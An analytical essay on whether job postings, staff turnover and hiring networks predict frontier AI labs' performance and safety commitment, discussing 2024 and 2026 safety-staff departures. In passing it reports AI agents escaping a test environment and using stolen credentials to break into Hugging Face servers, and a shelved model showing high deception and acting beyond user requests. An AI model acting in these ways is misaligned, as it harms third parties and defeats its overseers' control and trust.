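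An analyst can tell automation from trouble by looking at which jobs disappear. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. If automation is behind a slowdown, postings for monitoring work should fall well before postings for engineers who write serving code. If the lab is short of money, both should fall, probably along with spending on computing power. Internal support may be among the first areas to shrink. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

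Automation could reduce a lab's job postings for recruiters, which outsiders may treat as an early sign of its hiring plans. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's recruiting department moved to majority use of Codex, its coding agent, around April 2026, and that the average recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output through it. If each recruiter can handle more candidates as a result, OpenAI could advertise fewer recruiting jobs while planning to hire as many people as before.

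## Whether talent data predict how companies fare

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether talent indicators predict later results at frontier labs. The closest evidence comes from studies of thousands of other companies, most of which are publicly traded and so must publish their sales and profits.

### Job postings and later growth

Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, tested whether companies do better after they advertise more jobs. According to Maxey (2020), in *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance*, the study covered 2,255 public companies from August 2007 to December 2016, using listings that the job search engine LinkUp collects from employers' own websites. Each of the more than 2.8 million daily observations recorded the change in a company's open listings since the day before.

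According to a passage from the paper in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*, a company's staff, overheads, sales and earnings tended to grow in the year after its job postings rose. Revenue rose by more than expenses. The link was stronger when the company was probably adding jobs than when it was replacing people who had left.

Lev and Wu (2022), in *Identifying Overvalued Stocks with Corporate Job Postings*, reached a similar result with different data. They counted the new jobs a company advertised each year, so that old listings weren't counted repeatedly, and divided that number by the company's total assets. Across 17,780 annual observations, a posting rate one standard deviation higher was associated with sales growth about 2.5 percentage points higher the next year, which is 22% of the sample's average growth of 11.3%. Posting rates predicted sales growth at least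 three years ahead, even after Lev and Wu controlled for current sales growth. The link was stronger at companies that more often asked for a degree or long experience, as frontier labs usually do.

The two studies used data from different suppliers and different measures, so the relationship is probably real for large listed companies. But 2.5 points would be almost impossible to notice at a frontier lab such as Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

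### Staff turnover and later profits

Three of the same researchers, with Qin Li, then studied departures in *Employee turnover and firm performance* (Li, Lourie and colleagues, 2022). They estimated turnover from online profiles and found that companies with higher turnover had lower returns on assets (profit divided by assets) and slower sales growth in the next quarter. The link was stronger at small and young companies, and where the local labour market was tight. It disappeared when turnover was very low, so a lab that cuts its exit rate from 5% to 3% may gain nothing.

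The effect on profit seems to be small. *Employee turnover is costly*, from the investor Klement's newsletter, describes a 2020 draft of the study, which covered 3,612 US companies. In that draft, one extra percentage point of turnover reduced return on assets by 1.1% in the next quarter. If Klement means 1.1% of the return itself, a company that would have earned 2% on its assets would earn 1.98%, and ten extra points of turnover would lower the return to about 1.8%.

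Older research also found a weak link. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, by Julie Hancock and four colleagues, combined 48 independent samples. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported that the correlation between turnover and profits was −0.03, which means turnover accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in profits. The correlation was −0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation, for the quality and safety of an organisation's work, which staff control more directly.

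Turnover may be more informative when analysts compare departures from one team with failures in that team's work. *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) describes a study of accounting departments at more than 1,600 firms between 2008 and 2021. Firms that replaced more of their accountants were later more likely to misstate their accounts, file late or delay their earnings announcements. The equivalent at a frontier lab would be to compare departures from the team that trains new models with delays to those models, instead of all departures with revenue.

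People may also leave because they can see trouble coming. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, tested this with the LinkedIn histories of staff at the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. For each company and month they calculated

net outflow = (departures − arrivals) / headcount at the start of the month

An investor who bought shares in companies with a low net outflow of workers and bet against those with a high net outflow would have earned 0.42% a month more than standard models of risk predict. For companies in their first three years on the stock market, the figure was about 1.1% a month. Departures were more informative than arrivals, and moves by engineers, scientists and middle managers were especially informative. In a survey, workers said their employer's prospects had generally mattered more than personal factors,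 such as family, in their decisions about changing jobs.

Investors would probably have missed some of these moves as they happened, because the calculation relies on dates that many people add to their profiles late, although Agrawal and colleagues argue that investors could have followed them. *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* avoids the problem by using South Korean pension records, which give monthly counts of people joining and leaving and cover almost every employee.

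The evidence linking turnover to share prices is also weaker than the evidence linking it to profits. Li, Lourie and colleagues found a link between turnover and later stock returns as well, but Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did not find one in *Impact of Employee Retention Rate to Company Performance*. Their paper is a student project, but it covered 2,545 firms over ten years and did find lower profitability where turnover was high.

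Net outflow would be a poor way to compare frontier labs because it would always rank the fastest-growing lab first, no matter how many of its best researchers were leaving.

### Where the new hires come from

Li and colleagues, who built yearly networks of AI workers' moves between public companies, tested whether it also matters where a company's recruits used to work. They scored each company from 2010 to 2022 with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A company scores highly when workers arrive from companies that themselves score highly. The score of company i is

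PRᵢ = (1 − α)/N + α × Σⱼ PRⱼ × (wⱼᵢ / sⱼ)

where N is the number of companies, wⱼᵢ is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i that year, and sⱼ is the number who left j for any company in the network. The sum covers every company j, and α is 0.85. In other words, each company passes on 85% of its score to the companies its leavers join, in proportion to how many of them each one hires. All companies share the rest equally.

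Zeki Data found that 25% of people who had recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. In a network that included the labs, DeepMind would therefore pass at least 21% of its score to Anthropic and 12% to OpenAI. Losing these people would not directly lower DeepMind's score, because the formula rewards arrivals and has no penalty for departures. A company could lose half its researchers and still rank near the top if it kept hiring from other prominent companies.

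AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of companies' share of AI arrivals rose from 55.8% to 73.0%, while the equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%. Some of the increase may come from how Li and colleagues measured concentration. They left out companies with no AI arrivals, and when moves are rare, most of the remaining companies have only one or two arrivals each, which makes hiring look evenly spread. In Southeast Asia in 2010, for example, only eight companies had any AI arrivals, and all eight had the same number.

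The companies at the centre of the network also changed often. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of companies by PageRank. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% for the core based on other workers. They conclude that outsiders can still join the core. That may be true, but small numbers also make rankings unstable. Companies that employed AI workers averaged 1.65 AI arrivals and 156 other arrivals a year, so one or two people could move a company far up or down the AI ranking.

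### Centrality and company value

Li and colleagues' main result is that when a company's PageRank score was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the next year. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy all of a company's shares and take on its debt, minus its cash. The researchers compared each company with itself in other years, removed changes common to all companies, and controlled for assets, cash and numbers of AI and other staff. This part of the study used 20,413 annual observations of 3,329 companies.

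| Version of the test | Difference in next year's enterprise value |
|---|---|
| PageRank alone | 6.1% |
| Allowing for staff, assets and cash | 2.3% |
| The same, technology companies only | 4.8% |
| The same, 2010–2017 only | 1.6% |
| The same, 2018–2022 only | 0.7% |
| Also allowing for the previous year's value | 1.2% |

The last two figures are small enough to be due to chance. The result for 2018–2022 is the most relevant to today's labs, but it is too imprecise to show that the link had weakened. For scale, Anthropic's shares fell by 21% between their first trade and the close on the following day, a fall about nine times as large as the main result.

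Among companies with the same PageRank score, assets and number of other staff, having twice as many AI workers was associated with an enterprise value about 3.5% lower. This is another reason not to treat a lab's headcount as a measure of its strength.

The link with earnings was weaker than the link with value. An increase of one standard deviation in AI workers was associated with about 1.3% higher earnings (before interest, tax and similar charges), a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefits of AI workers may take years to reach profits.

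Investors may also have overpaid for companies whose staff had fashionable skills. Fedyk and Hodson (2020), in *Trading on Talent*, studied the career histories of 37 million employees of US public companies. They found that when an extra 10% of a company's employees were skilled in software engineering, its valuation was 2.4% higher, but its shares then returned about 0.7% a year less than expected. The skills that showed this pattern changed with fashion, from information technology and mobile networks in the early 2000s to software engineering, data analysis and web development after 2010. If the same is true of AI skills, hiring famous researchers could raise a lab's valuation without improving its business.

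### Companies that rose quickly

Li and colleagues also looked at what happened after a company suddenly became more central. They found 456 companies whose rank by PageRank rose sharply between 2013 and 2019, and could match 139 of them with companies that had no such jump. The companies in each pair were in the same region and industry and had similar earlier rankings, assets, AI staff and enterprise value.

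After the jump, the rising companies were worth about 10% more than their matches on average, with an uncertainty range from under 1% to about 21%. Their revenue was about 9% higher. Their earnings were also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The higher PageRank scores can't explain most of this gain. The companies stayed an average of 0.45 standard deviations above their matches, which by the study's main result should have added only about 1% to their value. The other nine points must have come from something else or from chance. These companies were also hiring more AI workers and spending more on research, so the jump in PageRank looks like one sign of a general expansion.

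That expansion could have come first. A company with a promising new product will attract both investors and job applicants, and its value will rise after the applicants arrive even if they contribute nothing. Economists call it reverse causation when a company's success attracts staff and an observer credits the staff with the success. Matching companies on their past doesn't solve the problem, because applicants and investors may both respond to prospects that don't yet appear in the accounts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

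Job postings have the same problem. *Output Fluctuations and Firm Recruitment Effort* (Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues, 2025) linked Danish companies' online job advertisements to their revenue and value added. Companies advertised more after lasting increases in output, but overall output growth was only weakly correlated with advertising. Postings could therefore predict next year's sales simply because managers advertise once they believe growth will last.

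Even with reverse causation, an outsider can use hiring data to make forecasts, because hiring reflects managers' confidence, which is useful information even if the new staff have no effect. But reverse causation is a serious problem for anyone arguing that a lab will fall behind because it lost researchers.

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of hiring. Among other methods, they used differences in how US states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect workers' ability to change jobs but have little to do with the new employer's prospects. They found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. If they are right, PageRank may be a poor guide to which recruits help a company, since hiring from a prominent bureaucracy raises a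 company's score more than hiring from an obscure but inventive start-up.

### Why the results transfer weakly to frontier labs

Li and colleagues' network leaves out the independent labs and combines staff moves at DeepMind with those of Alphabet's search and advertising staff. The ten most central US companies in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors, whose AI staff do very different work from people training frontier models. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the current competition for researchers.

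Some findings might apply more strongly to labs than to the average company. Labs are young and hire in a very tight market, two conditions under which Li, Lourie and colleagues found turnover more harmful. Anthropic is also newly listed, like the companies for which Agrawal and colleagues found the largest effect on share prices. It will now have to publish regular reports, and their wording may also give clues about turnover. Dey, Haslag and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover* that companies change how much they write about turnover, and in what tone, as their staff flows change, especially when most of their employees are highly skilled.

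However, there are far too few frontier AI labs to test these correlations. A researcher would need about 8,700 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.03, the figure for turnover and profits, and about 540 to have the same chance of detecting the −0.12 for quality and safety.

Anthropic's case is weak evidence that retention predicts revenue. The company had the highest retention rate in SignalFire's 2025 report and overtook OpenAI on revenue the following year. But Meta and Google don't publish separate revenue for their AI labs, so the comparison covers only two companies, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

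### A test for six labs

A fair test would set out the prediction and how to judge it in advance. For example, in January 2027 an analyst could publish the 2026 exit rates of research staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXSI and Mistral, and predict that labs with lower rates will have better models. The analyst would also name the public model ranking and the date in December that will be used to check the prediction.

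Model rankings are the most practical measure of how a lab fares because they cover every lab. Revenue would measure commercial health more directly, but most of the six labs don't publish it. Release delays would be more closely tied to the work of the people who left, but labs seldom commit publicly to a date, so an analyst would have to rely on leaks about internal deadlines.

Six labs can be ranked in 720 orders. Only 21 of these are close enough to the predicted order to meet the usual standard, which is that a result should have less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. Those 21 have a rank correlation of at least 0.83 with the predicted order (1 is a perfect match), so the exit rates would have to predict the order almost perfectly.

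Even a useful indicator would usually fail this test. If the true correlation between exit rates and later rankings were 0.5, far stronger than any found in the turnover research, the indicator would pass only about one time in six. A failure would therefore be very weak evidence against the indicator.

The analyst has to choose the indicator, the labs and the date beforehand, because a success would be unconvincing if the analyst had tried several indicators and reported the best one. If the analyst tests 20 unrelated combinations of indicator and outcome, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

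Repeating the test every quarter for two years would provide 48 observations, but they would not be independent, because a lab that leads in March usually still leads in June. If the correlation between quarters at the same lab were 0.8, the 48 observations would contain about as much information as seven independent ones. It would be better to study changes within each lab, such as whether models are later than planned after unusually many people leave the team that trains them.

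The indicator should also predict next year's ranking better than simply assuming it will be the same as this year's. Good labs attract good researchers, so low exit rates could match later rankings merely because they reflect the current one. The analyst can check for this by also comparing exit rates with the previous year's ranking. If they match that ranking better than the following year's, the labs' success probably explains their retention.

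A test this small could still refute a strong claim. Suppose someone claimed that exit rates predict model rankings with a correlation of 0.95. If the six labs showed no correlation, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time if the claim were true.

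## What staffing data show about a lab's attention to safety

Outsiders have little evidence of how seriously a lab takes safety, because no measure of it is comparable to revenue or a model ranking. Many judge by the safety jobs the lab advertises and by how many of its safety staff leave.

### Advertised safety jobs

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a job board, partly for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. In early 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* noted fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but gave no figures for either lab.

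The board's editors list only jobs that they think could help with the largest risks, and they accept that some of their choices are surely mistaken. They also got better at finding jobs over the years, and the board carried an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Better searching could explain the rise at DeepMind but not the fall at OpenAI. But if the editors grew warier of OpenAI after it lost many safety researchers in 2024, and stopped listing its borderline jobs, its count on the board would have fallen even if it was advertising as much as before.

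Between March 2023 and March 2026 the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Of these, 645 (18%) were at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, including 253 at Anthropic. That count is weak evidence that Anthropic gave safety a higher priority than its rivals, because it was also hiring quickly for other roles. Safety jobs as a share of each lab's own postings would be a fairer measure, but nobody seems to have published that figure for those three years.

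The labs asked for information security skills in 49% of their postings and research skills in only 37%. Other employers asked for information security skills in 12% of theirs. Security staff protect the public by stopping thieves from copying a model, since a thief could remove its safeguards. They also protect the lab's most valuable property, so a lab that cared nothing for the public would still want to hire them. These postings are therefore weak evidence of a lab's motives.

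A more recent count, from the anonymous web page *Coverage roster*, found 69 open roles at eight organisations outside the frontier labs on June 17, 2026. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, had 24 of them, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had three. The page leaves out four other organisations whose vacancies software can't easily read. It lists Anthropic with zero roles only because it excludes frontier labs from the count. The total is more useful as a rough measure of how many jobs are open to safety researchers who want to leave the biggest AI companies.

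### What counts as a safety job

Labs use the word "safety" for several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend. Other staff build filters that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Content moderators deal with spam, harassment and illegal images, much as they would at a social network.

A lab's total number of safety postings can rise while postings for the kind of safety work an observer cares about fall. Suppose a lab advertises 40 safety jobs, of which 15 are in alignment, 10 in preventing misuse and 15 in moderation. A year later it advertises 60, with 9 in alignment, 16 in preventing misuse and 35 in moderation. Its safety postings have risen by 50%, but its alignment postings have fallen by 40%. The total may have risen only because the lab gained many customers and needed more moderators.

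Searching for the word "safety" also misses relevant jobs, because many of their titles may not include it. Labs advertise for people to work on "evaluations", "preparedness" (planning for dangerous abilities before a model has them) and "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

Some jobs count as both safety work and product work. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment research and then made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The job description for an engineer who builds the data systems for that training would probably look the same whether the work improved safety, sales or both.

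### OpenAI's losses in 2024

The best-known case of safety staff leaving a lab involved OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in the spring, told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

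Not everyone who left OpenAI cited concerns about safety. John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, but wrote that he was not leaving because OpenAI lacked support for such research. He left Anthropic about six months later. Counting his first move as a criticism of OpenAI's safety work would contradict his own account, although people who leave on good terms have reasons to be polite.

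Some former employees had a financial reason not to criticise their lab. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the report, Altman said he had not known about this threat and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also barred criticism of the company. In July 2024 Anthropic said it was removing those terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

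Because of these agreements, the number of public critics is not a reliable measure of the number of private ones. Suppose five people leave one lab because they think it reckless, but an agreement keeps four of them quiet, while one person leaves a second lab for the same reason and is free to speak. Each lab then has one public critic. Silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Silence since then is somewhat better evidence, but people may still keep quiet because they own shares or hope to work with old colleagues again.

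### The departures of autumn 2026

Six people left OpenAI and Anthropic in disputes or with public warnings about safety between late August and early October 2026.

| | Lab and work | How they left | In a count of safety staff who quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety team | Resigned to join METR | Included |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | Resigned to leave the industry | Missed |
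| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety reports | Resigned | Included if report writing counts as safety work |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety and alignment | Dismissed | Included wrongly |

Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, got the most attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wrote on September 8 that neither company was acting responsibly. He complained that their safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

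Coxon resigned over safety, but a tally of safety staff would leave him out because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before quitting the industry. Other methods would do worse than the tally. A lab-to-lab ratio would count that move in Anthropic's favour, and a method that counts only moves to another employer would miss his departure from Anthropic.

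Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The two held similar views of the danger, but the departure figures include only Coxon because Hubinger stayed at the lab.

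Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his argument as a warning that this pace makes failures more likely. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account of the pace deserves more weight than most because he saw the launch process from the inside, but his view that the pace was dangerous is still one person's judgment.

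### The three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni is harder to interpret because the two sides disagree about why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

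On October 9 OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

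The three set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the company's working norms and were not the source of a leak to the press. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and its public statement.

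Outsiders can't tell from either side's published statements why OpenAI fired the researchers. A company that takes safety seriously still has to protect confidential information and might fire someone for sharing it carelessly, but a company that wanted less scrutiny could use the same policy as a pretext. The researchers know what they did, but both they and OpenAI have an interest in how people see it.

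The researchers' fear is easier to test than the motive for the firings. If OpenAI keeps giving METR and similar groups the access it gave them before October, and its staff keep publishing awkward findings with those groups, the damage was probably limited. If joint work mostly stops over the next year, the researchers were probably right about the effect of the firings.

OpenAI could evidently still attract experienced safety researchers after the departures of 2024. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A count of departures alone would miss such hires.

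### Why safety staff leave

When someone resigns and publishes a warning, the natural explanation is that they left in protest. That explanation is more convincing when leaving is expensive. Coxon and Benton left Anthropic before its stock-market listing in November 2026, so they may have given up a lot of money in unvested shares.

But some of the same exits can also be moves to where the person expects to do more good. Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that "This is not about one particular company". He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. His exit is therefore evidence that he valued outside checks, but weak evidence of how Anthropic compares with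 OpenAI. Leike, by contrast, left one frontier lab for its direct rival in 2024. If safety researchers mostly move one way between two labs, after allowing for the labs' size and growth, that is better evidence of how the two compare.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants more people to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, Bengio (2026) urged researchers to ask themselves whether they wanted to be part of the labs' race. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you".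 The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

If people follow Bengio's advice, the labs with the most safety-minded staff will probably lose the most people. A raw count of safety staff departures would then make the lab with the largest safety effort look worst, and the count would be zero at a lab with no safety staff.

The number of exits also depends on how many jobs exist elsewhere. Some of the 69 openings in June would have suited an alignment researcher badly, and METR had only three. A researcher who wants to leave a lab but stay in the field may have to wait for a vacancy. LawZero's new funding could therefore lead to a wave of exits in 2027 even if nothing changes at the labs.

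Ordinary turnover would also produce regular departures. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its safety teams, but suppose, for illustration, that they had 360 safety staff between them and 15% left each year. About six would then leave every six weeks. The table also lists six departures, including one person who did not work on safety. This comparison suggests that what these people said and how they left are more informative than how many left.

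Data can distinguish between some of these explanations. If safety staff leave at the same rate as other researchers, ordinary turnover is probably enough to explain it. If they leave twice as fast and go to non-profits, protest or a shift in where people think they can be useful becomes more likely. Dismissals need their own category, because in profile data Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who were dismissed from OpenAI, will look the same as people who resigned.

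### The exits that make the news

Reporters are more likely to cover a safety researcher who publishes an essay about leaving than one who leaves for family reasons, so the public record exaggerates the share of departures that are protests. Suppose 40 people leave safety teams in a year, eight of them in protest. If four of the eight speak out and reporters cover them, along with one of the other 32 people, protests will make up 80% of the departures in the news but only 20% of the total.

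People who leave publicly also encourage others to do so. Benton had planned to write about leaving "at some point", and did so that week because of Coxon's resignation. Bengio's appeal also quoted Coxon. These statements are therefore not fully independent evidence, but each person's account of conditions inside a lab is still useful.

Most of the people missing from departure data are employees who stayed. Benton wrote that many former colleagues at Anthropic were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". Some stayed because they expected less conscientious people to replace them. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about managing the speed of AI development. OpenAI reportedly had about 4,500 staff in March 2026, so the signers were at most about 9% of the company unless it had shrunk. Signing is a much smaller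 sacrifice than resigning, and some signers may have wanted only a modest slowdown. Even so, 394 signers are a much broader sample of opinion than a handful of departures.

### Clusters of departures

Several people will leave the same safety team at about the same time by chance more often than most people expect. Outsiders tend to look for a common cause when they see such a cluster.

Take a team of 30 in which 15% of people leave each year, with each person leaving independently and the lab replacing them promptly. The expected number of departures in a month is

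30 × 0.15 / 12 = 0.375

The chance of at least three departures in a given month is

1 − e^(−0.375) × (1 + 0.375 + 0.375²/2) ≈ 0.7%

For a team that an observer chose in advance, that would be a surprising month. But observers usually watch several teams and react to whichever one has a bad month. Six such teams have 72 team-months in a year, and the chance that at least one of them includes three or more departures is

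1 − (1 − 0.0067)^72 ≈ 38%

So in more than a third of years, an observer of six perfectly stable teams would see a cluster of three.

Clusters are even more common when friends leave together. If the yearly exit rate stays at 15% but half of the people who leave do so in pairs, the chance of at least three departures in a given month rises to about 2%, and the chance of at least one such month across the six teams to about 76%.

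A cluster of departures is stronger evidence of trouble if the observer chose which team to watch beforehand. Suppose again that exits are independent, and that 30% of safety staff leave each year at a troubled lab, compared with 15% at a sound one. For a team chosen in advance, three or more departures in a given month are about six times as likely at the troubled lab. The chance that at least one of six teams has such a cluster at some point in a year is 95% at the troubled lab and 38% at the sound one, a likelihood ratio of only 2.5.

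The yearly total is much more informative than the worst month, and an observer could easily use it to tell the two labs apart. Six teams of 30 would lose about 27 people a year at the lower rate, usually between 17 and 37, and about 54 at the higher rate.

OpenAI lost far more safety staff in 2024 than chance would explain, if Kokotajlo's figures are right. A group of 30 that normally loses 15% of its members a year would lose about three in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about three in a million. The chance would be higher if people left together, and some may have moved to other teams inside OpenAI, but the drop is large enough to show a change without a statistical test. The exits of autumn 2026 don't show such a clear change, because there are only a few of them, at two labs, and OpenAI initiated three.

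### Comparing departures with release decisions

A lab's decisions about its models are more direct evidence of its safety posture than its staffing is. On September 28, 2026, in the same weeks as the exits from OpenAI, the company confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI planned to launch it in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The decision not to release the model suggests more attention to safety than the exits do.

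Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. OpenAI had described it as state-of-the-art in software engineering, cybersecurity and several other areas, so shelving it was presumably expensive.

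Five days later Robinson published his essay about a company that rushed from launch to launch. The release decision alone would suggest that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a major product, but the departures alone would suggest that the company was ignoring or removing them.

The cancelled launch is the stronger evidence that OpenAI's tests mattered in at least one case. If OpenAI had treated its tests as a formality, it would probably have released the model. But it might have shelved the model for profit alone, since customers don't want software that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it.

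One cancelled launch doesn't refute Robinson's criticism either. He had written reports for 12 launches that went ahead, and his criticism was about the speed of the whole process.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's release decision in September depended on tests, methods and people it already had. Korbak had worked on why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If losing such people weakens the tests, the effect will show up in later models. Departures would then be a leading indicator of safety posture and release decisions a lagging one, so a good decision in September would not guarantee a good one in 2027. However, OpenAI may have replaced the people who left with equally capable ones.

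### What labs could disclose

Safety headcount would be the simplest useful disclosure, if labs counted alignment research, misuse prevention, security and content moderation separately and kept the same categories from year to year. They could also publish arrivals, resignations, dismissals and internal transfers for each category, along with the same figures for other researchers. Observers could then see whether safety staff leave unusually fast, instead of guessing from the news.

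Headcount can still mislead if staff lack the resources they need. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and gives the safety teams 1% of its research computing power. Each safety researcher then has about one-eleventh as much as every other researcher. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received the computing power the company promised it. Labs should therefore publish how much computing power their safety teams actually use. These figures need careful definitions, because a lab could inflate the safety share by counting ordinary product testing as safety work.

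Exit interviews could show why people left, which profile data do not. They would be most credible if an outside organisation conducted them, perhaps some months after people had left, and published the results for all leavers together. Team-level results could identify individuals, since a team of 30 that loses 15% of its staff each year has only four or five leavers. The organisation should also report how many leavers had signed agreements limiting what they could say. Asking people who stayed the same questions would help correct for critics being more likely to leave.

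Benton asks labs to disclose how quickly their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself, to report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards. None of these demands concerns staffing. The disclosures would show directly what a lab does about the dangers of its models, so outsiders would rely much less on inferences from resignations.
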